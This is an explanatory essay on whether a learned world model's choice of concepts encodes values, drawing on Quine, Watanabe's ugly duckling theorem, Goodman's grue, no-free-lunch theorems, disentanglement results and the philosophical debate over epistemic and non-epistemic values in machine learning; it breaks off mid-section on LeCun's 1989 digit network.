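# Whether a learned world model's choice of concepts already encodes values

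## What would it mean for a world model's concepts to encode values?

A world model is the part of a system that predicts what the system will observe, often given what the system does. A warehouse robot, for example, may use one to estimate where a box will slide if pushed. Engineers train world models on video, text and recordings of robots at work. No model can track everything, so each records some differences between situations and ignores others. A model of traffic may distinguish lorries from cars but ignore their paint. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether that choice can be neutral between goals, partly because people mean several different things when they say that a model's concepts "encode values".

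### World models and their concepts

Researchers have not settled on one definition of "world model". *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of work on robotic manipulation, lists some competing uses of the term. The chip maker NVIDIA applies it to systems that learn how environments behave and generate videos of them. Other researchers reserve it for video generators that take actions as input, and one line of work has the model predict its own compressed internal states instead of raw images. The survey finds that these uses all involve an internal representation of how an environment changes and how actions affect it. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) defines a world model as something that predicts how "task-relevant aspects of the environment may evolve", given a history of interaction and, optionally, a candidate sequence of actions. *World Models* (2026), a broader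 survey, describes agents as forming "compact representations" of their environment. The word "compact" implies that the model leaves things out and, in robotics at least, what stays in seems to depend on somebody's task, since the predictions are of "task-relevant" aspects. It is less clear whether the same holds for a model with no particular task.

An abstraction is a summary that keeps some information about a thing and discards the rest, as the temperature of a room summarises the motion of its air molecules. A model's ontology is the set of things, properties and categories it uses to describe the world; a weather model's ontology may include pressure fronts but not rainbows. A latent variable is a quantity in a model that nobody observes directly but that helps explain what people do observe. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the example of a die whose bias is unknown.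 People see only the rolls, but someone who knew the bias would learn nothing more about one roll from another. "Concept" is a loose word for any category or quantity in an ontology, whether or not English has a name for it.

A programmer can write an ontology by hand, but nobody does this for a neural network, which is a long chain of arithmetic containing adjustable numbers, often billions of them. During training, the network makes a prediction, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This repeats a great many times. Nobody specifies the concepts, but training can still produce them. Suppose the network has to predict the next frame in videos of thrown balls. It will do much better if its internal activity tracks the ball's position and speed than if it copies the previous frame, so training tends to produce something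 that works like position and speed. Wentworth and Lorell note that present-day networks seem to contain a lot of structure that people can interpret, including apparent representations of human concepts. People still choose the data, the network's design and the objective, meaning the quantity that training pushes the system to improve, and any of these choices can affect which concepts form.

### The same predictions from different concepts

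W. V. O. Quine gave a famous reason to doubt that good predictions require one particular set of concepts, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* sets out in detail. A translator meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, the speaker says "gavagai", and the translator writes down "rabbit". A second translator writes down "undetached rabbit-part". Wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one, so every occasion that supports the first translation supports the second equally well. "Rabbit time-slice", meaning a momentary stage in a rabbit's life, fits the same occasions. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct, which is a much stronger claim than that the fact is hard to discover. Critics have resisted this conclusion, and Williams (2008), in *Gavagai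 again*, mentions purported counterexamples from Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor, among others.

World models raise a more modest version of the problem, which survives even if Quine overreached. As Wentworth and Lorell put it, two models can make exactly the same testable predictions and have radically different internal structures. A coin is enough to show this. Suppose that nobody knows the coin's bias p, the chance that it lands heads, and that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the outset. A first model treats p as a latent variable. To find the probability of heads, heads, tails, it averages over all the values p might have:

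∫₀¹ p²(1 − p) dp = 1/12

A second model contains no bias at all. It contains an imaginary urn with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails". For each flip the model draws a ball, predicts that result, and returns the ball together with another of the same mark. The probability of heads, heads, tails is now:

1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12

The two models agree on every sequence, since both assign probability h! t! / (h + t + 1)! to any particular sequence with h heads and t tails. Yet in the first model the coin has a fixed bias that the flips gradually reveal, while in the second it has no fixed bias and each result makes the same result more likely on the next flip.

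Observation alone cannot distinguish these two models, but an intervention might. If somebody placed the coin heads up by hand and counted that as a flip, the urn model, taken literally, would raise its forecast for heads and the bias model would not. A model that has to predict the effects of actions is therefore more constrained than one that only has to predict observations, though more than one model may still fit.

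The two models also differ in what a goal can refer to. The instruction "use only fair coins" refers directly to p in the first model, but in the second it could refer only to the share of heads in an endless run of flips. An agent that switched from the first model to the second would face a small version of what AI researchers call an ontological crisis, in which an agent's goals refer to something that its new world model doesn't contain.

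### Three senses of "encodes values"

If predictive success alone does not select the concepts, something else must help select them. Whether that includes values depends on what it means to encode them, and the word "weed" helps distinguish the possible meanings.

The Weed Science Society of America's *Do you have a weed, noxious weed, invasive weed or “superweed”?* defines a weed as a plant that causes economic or ecological damage, creates health problems for people or animals, or is undesirable where it grows. Its examples include crabgrass and common lambsquarters. No biological characteristic sets weeds apart from other plants. Philosophy Talk's *Is Being Human More Like Being a Weed than Like Being Water?* illustrates this with an alien botanist who knows everything about the form, ecology and evolution of Earth's plants but still could not pick out the weeds. To do so, the botanist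 would have to learn how people talk about plants, perhaps by taking gardening lessons.

**Value-dependent selection.** A model's concepts encode values in this sense if somebody's or something's goals affected which concepts the model learned. The boundary of "weed", for example, depends on gardeners' aims, and it differs in northern India, where cooks use lambsquarters as a leaf vegetable. This is a claim about the concepts' history, and the concepts themselves may show no sign of it. How long a seed survives in the soil is a biological fact that can be stated without reference to anyone's preferences. But if agronomists record it only for certain species because farmers lose money to them, goals have still shaped the record.

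**Represented values.** After the gardening lessons, the botanist knows which plants gardeners consider unwanted and can predict which ones they will pull up. This information about what people count as good or bad is as factual as information about the plants' height, and a model can contain it in the same way.

**Held values.** A system holds values, in the sense used here, when it is itself disposed to bring about some outcomes rather than others. The botanist knows which plants count as weeds but may be indifferent to them, or even like them, and so have no disposition to pull them. A system can also have such a disposition with hardly any knowledge. A mechanical hoe that cuts every plant between the crop rows tends to produce bare soil, though it contains no information about what farmers want.

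A claim of value-dependent selection has to specify whose goals influenced the selection, and at what stage. Gardeners' aims determined what "weed" covers, but the alien botanist learned the concept to predict gardeners. Any accurate model of a world with people in it will contain many such concepts ("trespass", "bargain", "dessert"), because people's aims affect what happens. Finding one in a network shows that the data came from creatures with goals, but not that the network's builders favoured those goals, let alone that the network does.

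The three claims also call for different evidence. The natural test for value-dependent selection is to train the same kind of system again with a different goal and compare the concepts. Evidence of represented values comes from what an investigator can read from the model's internal activity, and evidence of held values comes from what the system does when several outcomes are open to it. These claims are easy to confuse. Someone who finds a pattern of activity that tracks whether a text describes harm has evidence of represented values, but would need much more to conclude that the network is against harm.

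### Epistemic and non-epistemic values

The word "values" is also ambiguous. Philosophers of science distinguish epistemic values, which are standards that serve the aim of true belief, from non-epistemic values, which are all the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* also calls epistemic values "cognitive" and lists predictive accuracy, scope, unification, explanatory power, simplicity and coherence with other accepted theories. It calls non-epistemic values "contextual", and its examples include pleasure, justice, equality and the conservation of nature.

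Epistemic values can conflict. A researcher fitting a curve to scattered data points can choose a complicated curve that passes close to all of them or a simple one that misses some, and the data do not determine how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. Philosophers tend to regard this judgement as harmless because they take both accuracy and simplicity to be signs of truth. Many of them have been warier of contextual values and have held what the encyclopedia calls the value-free ideal, that scientists should minimise the influence of these values when they gather evidence and decide which theories to accept. Almost everyone grants that contextual values influence the earlier choice of which problem to study.

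A network trained to predict is optimised for accuracy, often with some pressure towards simplicity as well. If those count as values, every learned ontology depends on values and there is little to dispute. The more contestable claim is that non-epistemic values also shape the ontology, so that two learners that give accuracy equal weight would divide the same world into different concepts because they or their makers had different goals. The scientist's separation between choosing a problem and assessing the evidence is also harder to apply to a network. Choosing a training set determines both the problem and the evidence, so a value that influences the choice of problem, which is uncontroversial, may also affect the network's concepts.

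The philosopher Helen Longino has challenged the distinction between epistemic and non-epistemic values. She has argued that standards such as simplicity and consistency are not purely epistemic, and that relying on them can bring political and social values into scientific judgement. If she is right, appealing to simplicity does not guarantee neutrality.

### What depends on the answer

Suppose a farmers' cooperative trains a model on photographs of fields to forecast wheat yields, and the model puts every green thing that is not wheat into a single category. Later a conservation group wants to use the same model to protect milkweed, the plant that monarch caterpillars eat. If learned concepts are neutral between goals, models should rarely lump plants together like this. Milkweed differs from its neighbours in sap, leaves and insect visitors whatever anyone wants from the field, so a good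 model would already keep it separate, and the group would only have to attach a new goal. If concepts are not neutral, the model may lack the distinction the group needs, partly because of what the cooperative chose to forecast.

Some plans for building safe AI depend on the same issue. *Convergence of abstractions*, a short statement of a research direction in AI safety, starts from the observation that people state their values in terms of the abstractions they use. If a system's world model represented human values accurately enough, designers could build a relatively simple optimiser around it and point the optimiser at that representation. Its proponents say this is far from a sufficient plan, but they think it could be a key stage in one. In the terms above, the plan uses represented values to produce held ones. The learning stage must preserve the distinctions that human values depend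 on, and value-dependent selection in favour of some other goal is one way they could be lost. The plan looks easier if the environment mostly determines which abstractions a system learns. If the choice is largely open, decisions about data and training have already settled part of what the system's goal will be, perhaps without anyone noticing.

One of the debate's two opposed starting positions is that concepts depend on purpose. A concept is a tool, on this view, and no one can judge whether it is a good one until someone specifies what it is for. "Weed" is a favorable example, because whether a plant counts as a weed depends on what people want to grow. People who take this position often draw on the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that a word's meaning lies largely in its use within shared practices. Brigandt raises a related worry in the philosophy of science. *How to philosophically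 tackle kinds without talking about ‘natural kinds’* argues that philosophers should drop the label "natural kinds" because it obscures the part that human interests play in classification.

On the other position, reality determines which concepts are useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of the natural world rather than human interests and actions. Gold is an easy example, because everything classified as gold shares an atomic structure, and knowing that a thing is gold supports many further inferences about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* contrasts gold with "footwear under $100", a category that reflects a shopper's budget. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that anyone who denies that natural kinds exist needs another explanation of why certain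 categories work so much better than others. In AI research, this position appears as the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Erik, Leon and Lawrence's *Natural Abstractions* summarises as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions.

Someone who thinks that reality dictates concepts can accept that "weed" is an exception, while a person who ties concepts to purpose can accept that nearly all creatures need to stay alive and that this shared need is enough to give them many of the same concepts. Agreement between learners is therefore compatible with both positions, so a better test is to compare learners that have the same evidence but different goals.

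## Can anything be sorted into concepts without prior assumptions?

Four results from logic, philosophy and machine learning suggest that evidence alone cannot determine a set of concepts. If it could, two learners with the same evidence would form the same concepts, whatever their goals. People sometimes conclude more from these results than they prove, so the exact statements matter.

### The ugly duckling theorem

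One obvious way to form concepts is to group similar things, measuring similarity by the number of properties they share. In the 1960s the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that if every possible property counts equally, all pairs of things are equally similar. He named this the theorem of the ugly duckling, because by this measure a duckling resembles a swan as closely as another swan does.

Take four plants: wheat, lambsquarters, common milkweed and narrowleaf milkweed. A predicate is anything that can be true or false of a plant, and here every possible selection from the four counts as one. Each plant is either in a selection or out of it, so there are 2⁴ = 16 predicates. "Is a milkweed" is one of them, and so is "is either wheat or common milkweed", though English has no word for it. The two milkweeds share exactly four predicates:

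- the one true of the milkweeds alone
- the one true of the milkweeds and wheat
- the one true of the milkweeds and lambsquarters
- the one true of all four plants

Common milkweed and wheat also share four predicates, by the same reasoning. In general, with n objects, a predicate that is true of two given objects may include or leave out each of the other n − 2, so every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² predicates. Bartlett (2015), in *The Species Problem and Its Logic*, counts eight per pair in a case with four objects by including the four predicates that both objects lack, but the number is still the same for every pair.

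Even if we reject silly predicates like "wheat or common milkweed" and compare plants only by features somebody can observe, such as milky sap and broad leaves, we can still call a plant "matched" if it has both of these features or neither.

| Plant | Milky sap | Broad leaves | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common milkweed | yes | yes | yes |
| Narrowleaf milkweed | yes | no | no |
| Lambsquarters | no | yes | no |
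| Wheat | no | no | yes |

Common milkweed differs from narrowleaf milkweed in one respect and from wheat in two if we compare sap and leaves. If we compare leaves and matching instead, those counts are reversed. "Matched" seems contrived because its definition mentions sap and leaves, but "milky sap" can be defined just as well from the other two features, since a plant has milky sap if it is both broad-leaved and matched, or neither. There is no logical reason to start from one pair of features instead of the other. Admitting every feature definable from sap and leaves brings back all 16 predicates, which make the three plants equally similar to one another again.

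All pairs score the same only if the predicates are weighted equally. If "is a milkweed" counts for five and every other predicate for one, the two milkweeds score 8 and every other pair scores 4. Someone who believes in natural kinds may say that only a few of the 16 predicates pick out real properties, which amounts to giving the rest a weight of zero. That may well be right, but it is a claim about plants that does not follow from the theorem.

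Watanabe still thought classification was possible. He wrote in 1965 that his aim was to "save our beloved Andersen and science", and the same paper set out an algorithm by which a computer could classify objects. He concluded that anyone who recognises classes of similar things is attaching unequal importance to predicates, and that "this weighting has an extra-logical origin". In the passages that Bartlett quotes, Watanabe does not specify that origin any further. Bartlett himself calls the choice of weights an expression of "needs, interests, and utilities", and argues that a person or machine that attends to one property must be treating it as important and therefore as valuable. The inference from important to valuable is hasty, since a property can be important simply because it helps to predict other properties. *The Foundations of Cognitive Relativity*, a 1991 paper on the theory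 of science, explicitly links concepts to values. Its abstract calls for concepts to merge with evaluation guided by "occasion-dependent values", though it adds that science has in practice developed along a single path.

Bartlett applies the theorem to biology, where researchers have advocated more than twenty definitions of "species" in three decades, and concludes partly on this basis that no definition can be uniquely correct. The theorem seems too weak to support that conclusion. It shows that logic doesn't determine the weights, but biologists might still have good reason to prefer some weights to others, such as evidence about which animals interbreed.

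### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman reached the same count of shared properties in 1972, apparently without knowing of Watanabe's work. He had already raised a closely related problem about prediction in the 1950s. A thing is "grue" if it is green and somebody examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" have both held without exception. Someone who expects the first pattern to continue will predict that an emerald dug up in 2031 will be green, while someone who expects the second to continue will predict that it will be blue.

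Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" is not a reason to rule it out, because which definitions mention a date depends on the words a speaker starts with. His argument has the same form as the point about matched plants. Let "bleen" apply to things that are blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2030, and bleen otherwise", so for that speaker the definition of "green" is the one that mentions a date. One common objection is that a colour meter can detect green without a clock, whereas a grue detector would need one. This is a real difference, but people know how colour meters behave from past experience, and expecting them to behave the same way after 2030 is another induction.

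In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) treats the grue emerald and the ugly duckling as cases of the same kind of relativity and proves a general theorem that covers both. Goodman's example also shows that more data of the same kind would not solve the problem, because every green emerald observed before 2030 is also grue. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) explain in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* that even a guarantee that induction works would not help much, because nobody would yet know which of the many past patterns to extend.

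Goodman's own solution was to look at the history of language. People have used "green" in many predictions and "grue" in almost none, so "green" is, in his term, better entrenched. Entrenchment selects one predicate over the other, but it doesn't explain why people settled on "green" in the first place. Colour vision may track something stable in the world, or it may have helped our ancestors find fruit, or both.

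### No free lunch

Machine learning has a more general version of the problem. In supervised learning, a learner receives some inputs together with the correct answers, called labels, and has to predict the labels of other inputs. Suppose that the inputs are the four plants and the question is whether monarch caterpillars eat them. The learner is told that they eat common milkweed and do not eat wheat. One learner concludes that caterpillars eat plants with milky sap, and another that they eat plants with broad leaves. Both rules fit the two examples perfectly. For the two plants that the learners have not seen, four combinations of answers remain possible:

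| Eat narrowleaf milkweed? | Eat lambsquarters? | Sap rule scores | Leaf rule scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 50% | 50% |
| yes | no | 100% | 0% |
| no | yes | 0% | 100% |
| no | no | 50% | 50% |

Each rule averages 50% across the four rows, and so does any other, because any prediction about an unseen plant is correct in two of them. Changing the two known labels would still leave four rows like these, so the average over all 16 labellings is also 50%. In reality, caterpillars eat narrowleaf milkweed and leave lambsquarters alone, and the sap rule is right, but the two examples don't show this.

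Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, state the theorem for any finite set of inputs. If there are k possible labels and every labelling is equally probable, every learner has an expected error rate of (k − 1)/k on the inputs it has not seen. This is because the labels of the seen inputs carry no information about an unseen one, so each of its k possible labels still has probability 1/k.

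David Wolpert, who published the first versions of the theorem in the 1990s, applies it even to cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between learning methods. A researcher holds back part of the data, tests each method on it, and keeps the one that does best. In "anti-cross-validation", the researcher keeps the one that does worst. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that the two procedures perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

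Critics reply that it is strange to care about this average. Lattimore and Hutter point out that if every sequence of sky colours is equally probable, a thousand years of blue skies give no reason to expect blue tomorrow. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote Rao and colleagues, who had earlier called this assumption the definition of "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible", so it is unsurprising that all learners do equally badly under it.

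Wolpert accepts that the real world is probably not like this and says he never meant to recommend the uniform average. He shows that a learner's performance is an inner product, the sum over all possible problems of each problem's probability times how well the learner does on it. Performance therefore depends on how well the learner suits the problems it will actually meet. Knowing only that some problems are more probable than others doesn't show which of two learners is better, because the uneven probabilities could favour either. Wolpert adds that the learners tie again if one averages over all possible distributions of problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that treating all distributions alike repeats the questionable assumption of treating all problems alike, and they think Wolpert has to justify it.

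One version of the theorem avoids the argument. In this version, every learner does badly in some situation where another learner does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite the form in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook, where a learner chooses between two labels and receives examples of at most half the inputs. For any such learner, there is a distribution on which its expected error over all inputs is at least a quarter, while another learner makes no errors.

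In outline, the proof makes all inputs equally likely. At least half of them are unseen, and averaged over all labellings, the learner gets half of the unseen ones wrong, so its average error is at least ½ × ½ = ¼. An average can't exceed all the numbers in it, so at least one labelling must give an error of ¼ or more. A learner that outputs that labelling whatever the data makes no errors on it. The uniform average is only a step in the proof, which doesn't assume that the world is random.

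This weaker theorem still shows that every learner working from data alone needs an inductive bias, meaning assumptions that lead it to prefer one generalisation over others that fit the data equally well. The sap rule and the leaf rule each have one, but that does not make all biases equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard methods should not count as working from data alone, because the user also supplies a model, such as a class of permitted rules. The method can then be justified relative to the model, by a proof that it will do about as well as the best rule in the class. The user still has to determine whether the class contains a good rule for caterpillars.

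Lattimore and Hutter propose one bias for all purposes, which is to expect simple patterns. They measure the complexity of a string of symbols by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million ones have a very short program ("print one million ones"), whereas a record of a million coin tosses would probably need a program about a million bits long. They prove that if simple labellings are more probable than complex ones, some learner can beat random guessing. They call this first result "extremely weak" because it guarantees only an error rate somewhat below one half, even when the learner has seen nearly all the inputs. They then prove stronger results for problems with a lot of structure and well-chosen training examples.

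The choice of examples can matter a great deal. In one illustration, the inputs are the 16 four-digit binary strings from 0000 to 1111, and the correct label is the first digit. A learner that receives the first eight strings sees only zeros as labels. The simplest rule that fits is "always zero", which is wrong on the remaining eight. A random selection of strings would probably have revealed the pattern.

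Simplicity also depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters the measured complexity by at most a constant, which hardly matters for very long strings but can matter a lot for short ones. A language with "grue" built in and "green" left out would make the grue hypothesis shorter than the green one. Wolpert replies that arguments from this branch of mathematics depend on assuming a particular distribution over problems. This is true, though expecting simple patterns is a far more plausible assumption than expecting none.

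### Learning concepts without labels

World models learn largely from unlabelled observations. Researchers working on disentanglement have tried to find the right concepts from such observations alone. If pictures of leaves vary in size, brightness and angle, a disentangled representation has a separate latent variable for each. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled data cannot guarantee such a representation without further assumptions.

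A case with two variables shows how the proof works. Suppose that the pictures vary only in size, z₁, and brightness, z₂, and that these are independent and follow normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two new variables:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

These are also independent, with the same normal distributions. A network that stored u₁ and u₂ could recover size and brightness by applying the same two formulas again, so it could generate the same pictures with the same probabilities. Yet each of its variables mixes size with brightness. The formulas turn the axes of a graph by 45 degrees and flip one of them. Any other angle would also work, so there are infinitely many such alternatives. If the original variables are independent but not normal, the proof first stretches each one into a normal variable, then turns the axes and undoes the stretching. We cannot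 tell from the pictures which set of variables is the right one, just as we could not tell from a record of coin flips whether it came from the coin with a fixed bias or the urn.

Such a theorem leaves open whether the methods engineers use have helpful biases. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models, using six well-known methods and seven sets of images whose true factors were known. Some models separated the factors well, but the random starting point of training and each method's settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. The researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without using the true factors, and no clear sign that models with better-separated factors needed fewer examples to learn later tasks. The biases of these six methods were evidently not enough to separate the factors reliably, although another method's might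 be.

Later work recovers the factors by making more assumptions. Statisticians call latent factors identifiable if the distribution of the data determines them, apart from harmless differences such as their order or scale. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2020) proved that the factors can be identifiable when the learner also observes something that changes how they vary, such as the time each picture was taken.

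The leaves show why this helps. Suppose that size has variance 4 in spring and 1 in autumn, while brightness has variance 1 in spring and 4 in autumn. The covariance of u₁ and u₂, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is half of size's variance minus half of brightness's, which gives 1.5 in spring and −1.5 in autumn. With equal numbers of pictures from each season, the two covariances cancel out overall, but a learner that knows the season can detect that u₁ and u₂ are not independent within each season. If it assumes that the true factors are independent within each season, it can reject this pair. The general theorem requires the factors to vary in enough different ways, along with some technical conditions.

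*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) showed that a learner can also separate the factors if it receives pairs of pictures in which some factors change and others stay the same, even without being told which ones changed. Neighbouring frames of a video might provide such pairs, since a leaf can turn in the wind without changing size. In that case the physical world determines which factors change together, although somebody still has to assume that the factors worth separating are the ones that can change separately. If a person selects the pairs instead, their interests may affect which factors the model separates.

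### What has to come from outside the data

In all four cases, something besides the data has to favour some distinctions over others. The results do not show whether this is a belief about the world or a preference. The philosopher Ravit Dotan has argued from the no-free-lunch theorem that non-epistemic values must be involved, though critics dispute this. In a neural network it may be neither a belief nor a preference, at least not deliberately, because part of the bias comes from a design that engineers may have chosen mainly for its training speed.

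We can't tell from the weights which it is. A chemist might weight milky sap heavily when classifying plants because plants that have it often share other chemistry, while a farmer might do the same because milkweed poisons sheep. Both would sort the plants in a field the same way. But new findings about sap could persuade the chemist that the weight was a mistake, whereas the farmer might drop it after selling the sheep.

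## Does needing assumptions mean needing values?

The chemist gives weight to milky sap because of a belief about plants, while the farmer is guided by a wish to keep sheep alive. Some philosophers argue that anyone who draws conclusions beyond the data must rely at some point on non-epistemic values as well as beliefs. If they are right, no learner's concepts can be neutral between goals, even in principle. Their opponents agree that learners need assumptions. Andrews (2025) argues in *The Immortal Science of ML* that machine learning has to draw on concepts or theory before it can infer anything. It is not obvious, though, that needing a theory means needing values.

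### Dotan's argument

Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, uses the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that non-epistemic values play a role in theory choice. Earlier philosophers had mostly relied on case studies. Dotan's 2018 summary, *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, explains that a sceptic can always reply that the scientists in the case were imperfect, or that values matter only in politically charged fields. A theorem about all learning algorithms would apply to every field and even to a flawless reasoner.

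Dotan argues that a learning algorithm picks a hypothesis based on data, so a result about algorithms is also a result about choosing theories. The theorem ranks no algorithm above another without assumptions about the problem. She concludes that accuracy alone cannot rank hypotheses such as the sap rule and the leaf rule.

Averaged over all problems, preferring the simpler rule is no more accurate than preferring the more complicated one. A scientist who turns to simplicity as another epistemic value therefore has to justify it without appealing to accuracy, and it is hard to see what a purely epistemic justification would be.

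The third step is that something has to break the tie, and non-epistemic values are the natural candidates. This claim is weaker than the other two because other things could also break the tie.

### Equal chances for what?

In *Non-epistemic Values and the Automation of Science*, Sikorski and Liu (2025) reject the first step, the claim that the theorems make all hypotheses equal in average expected error. The equality comes from treating every possible labelling as equally probable. Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about probability, shows why that is a strange way to represent having no assumptions.

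In Bas van Fraassen's version, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and we want the probability that a cube's side is at most 1 cm. If the two labels "up to 1 cm" and "over 1 cm" are equally probable, the answer is 1/2. If we instead sort the cubes by the area of a face, which can be up to 4 cm², into four equal bands and treat those as equally probable, the lowest band gets a probability of 1/4. Sorting by volume into eight equal bands gives 1/8. But a cube's side is at most 1 cm exactly when its face is at most 1 cm² and its volume is at most 1 cm³, so the same fact gets three different probabilities.

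Critics argue that this creates a dilemma for Dotan. If she allows every description of the cubes, her probabilities contradict one another. If she picks one description as correct, she has assumed something about the problem, and the theorem no longer represents a reasoner who assumes nothing.

Picking a description is a small choice of ontology. Suppose a learner sorts plants into those that monarch caterpillars eat and those they don't. If it treats the categories as equally likely, it gives an unseen plant a 1/2 probability of being monarch food. A learner with three categories (plants that monarchs eat, plants that only other insects eat, and plants that no insect eats) would give it 1/3. The theorem applies only after the list of categories is settled, so it can't show whether settling the list required values. The critics say that accuracy could guide the choice of description, which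 is plausible for cubes but needs a separate argument for a model of a whole environment.

Dotan can make her argument without the uniform average. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, calls that average question-begging but points out that she needs only the weaker premise that pursuing accuracy requires further assumptions. The version of the theorem in which every learner fails on some problem where another succeeds is enough to support that premise. Her case then depends on the second and third steps.

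### Whether a belief can fill the gap

Sterkenburg thinks the second step is hasty. A biologist might consider only rules about plant chemistry because insects' diets tend to depend on it. This assumption is a claim about insects that could be false, not a general virtue such as simplicity. The biologist adopts it hoping to predict accurately, which seems to be a clearly epistemic motive.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also argue that every inference may need some assumption without there being one assumption, such as "nature is uniform", that supports them all. Similarly, every letter needs an address, but they don't all need the same one. An engineer therefore has to defend a model only for the problem at hand.

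The biologist's belief presumably came from earlier observations, which needed assumptions of their own, and so on without end. This is David Hume's problem of induction, which Sterkenburg doesn't claim to solve. He replies that values wouldn't solve it either, because wanting healthy sheep doesn't justify expecting tomorrow's plants to behave like today's.

Johnson (2024), in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, suggests that values can enter here because justification has to stop at some point, and the decision to stop is a practical one. Sterkenburg replies that this assumes designers actually make such a decision. Even if they do, the decision explains only why they stopped checking. Evidence about caterpillars can still show that the belief they stopped at is false.

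Sikorski and Liu offer the Robot Scientist, which King and colleagues presented in 2004, as a working example of inference without non-epistemic values. The system proposes hypotheses, designs and runs experiments, and interprets the results. Sikorski and Liu argue that only epistemic values play a part in how it constructs and tests hypotheses. This may well be true of the testing, but a machine needs a vocabulary in which to state its hypotheses, and automating the later steps does not show how that vocabulary should be chosen.

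### Can the two kinds of value be separated?

Johnson's main argument builds on Helen Longino's challenge to the distinction between epistemic and non-epistemic values, and does not depend on the no-free-lunch theorem. Johnson finds two arguments in Longino's challenge.

The first concerns how people justify their standards. One traditional standard is that a new theory should be consistent with accepted ones. Longino contrasts this with novelty, a standard that favours theories that depart from accepted ones. If the accepted theories have helped to hide the oppression of women, a feminist has a political reason to prefer novelty, while a preference for consistency helps to keep things as they are. Johnson concludes that choosing either standard is political.

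Her second argument is that a standard such as simplicity can take on the values of the society in which it is used. In 1992 the US drug regulator approved the sleeping pill Ambien with the same recommended dose for men and women. The trials had not accounted for average differences in metabolism between them. About twenty years later, researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice as much as they should, and that many women still had enough of the drug in their blood the next morning to impair their driving. Johnson argues that the trial researchers had followed the epistemic value of simplicity, but that because their society treats men as the default, the simple theory they used was based on male bodies.

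The trials in effect used an ontology with one kind of patient when two would have predicted better. Johnson's explanation of why nobody noticed for so long is believable, and if it is right, this is a case of value-dependent selection. But that doesn't show that epistemic and political standards are inseparable, because someone with no interest in equality could have discovered the single category's wrong predictions by measuring women's blood. The case is harder when two sets of categories predict equally well.

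Sterkenburg also doubts that every standard reflects the politics of its setting. Theorists developed general learning rules, such as Bayes's rule for updating probabilities, for what look like epistemic reasons, and an engineer in any society can rely on their proofs. He admits that the theorists had practical motives too. Much of the theory assumes that examples arrive independently from one fixed source, partly because this makes the mathematics easier.

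### The cost of being wrong

The argument from inductive risk starts from the possibility that any conclusion beyond the data is mistaken. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that how sure a scientist must be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. Heather Douglas later added that scientists' authority increases the harm their mistakes can do. Johnson applies the argument to a program that recognises human shapes. An accuracy of 75% would be tolerable if the program switched on office lights, but it would need to be nearly perfect if it helped a self-driving car avoid pedestrians.

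A little arithmetic shows where the values enter. Let p be the probability that the shape ahead is a person, B the cost of braking for nothing, and C the cost of hitting someone. Braking has an expected cost of (1 − p)B and driving on has an expected cost of pC, so the car should brake when

p > B / (B + C)

If braking needlessly were as bad as hitting someone, the car should brake when p is above 1/2. If hitting someone is 999 times worse, it should brake when p is above 1/1000. No amount of evidence about shapes determines the ratio of B to C.

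Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report a hypothesis's probability, p, and leave the decision to others. Johnson gives Rudner's answer, that anyone who reports p has accepted another hypothesis, that p is the right degree of confidence, and that accepting this could also be a harmful mistake. She adds that people use most machine-learning programs to classify and decide, not just to estimate probabilities.

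Jeffrey's reply fits world models better than it fits most programs, since a world model can supply p while a separate planner applies the threshold. Judgments about how bad each error would be could then affect only the planner. They also affect the model's concepts if engineers build them into the loss function, the formula that scores errors during training. But the threshold already presupposes that the model has a category for people. A model that recognised only "obstacles" could not treat a pedestrian differently from a cardboard box. Engineers might want the distinction because they care about pedestrians, or because pedestrians move in ways that boxes do not. The argument from inductive risk shows that the threshold must depend on somebody's values, but not which of these reasons produced the category.

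### Choices that the evidence does not force

Sterkenburg tests his view on a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits from postcodes. The designers built in what they knew about shapes, for instance that a detector useful in one part of an image is probably useful in others, and that a digit shifted slightly to one side is still the same digit. These assumptions restricted the rules the network could learn, and the designers made them for epistemic reasons.

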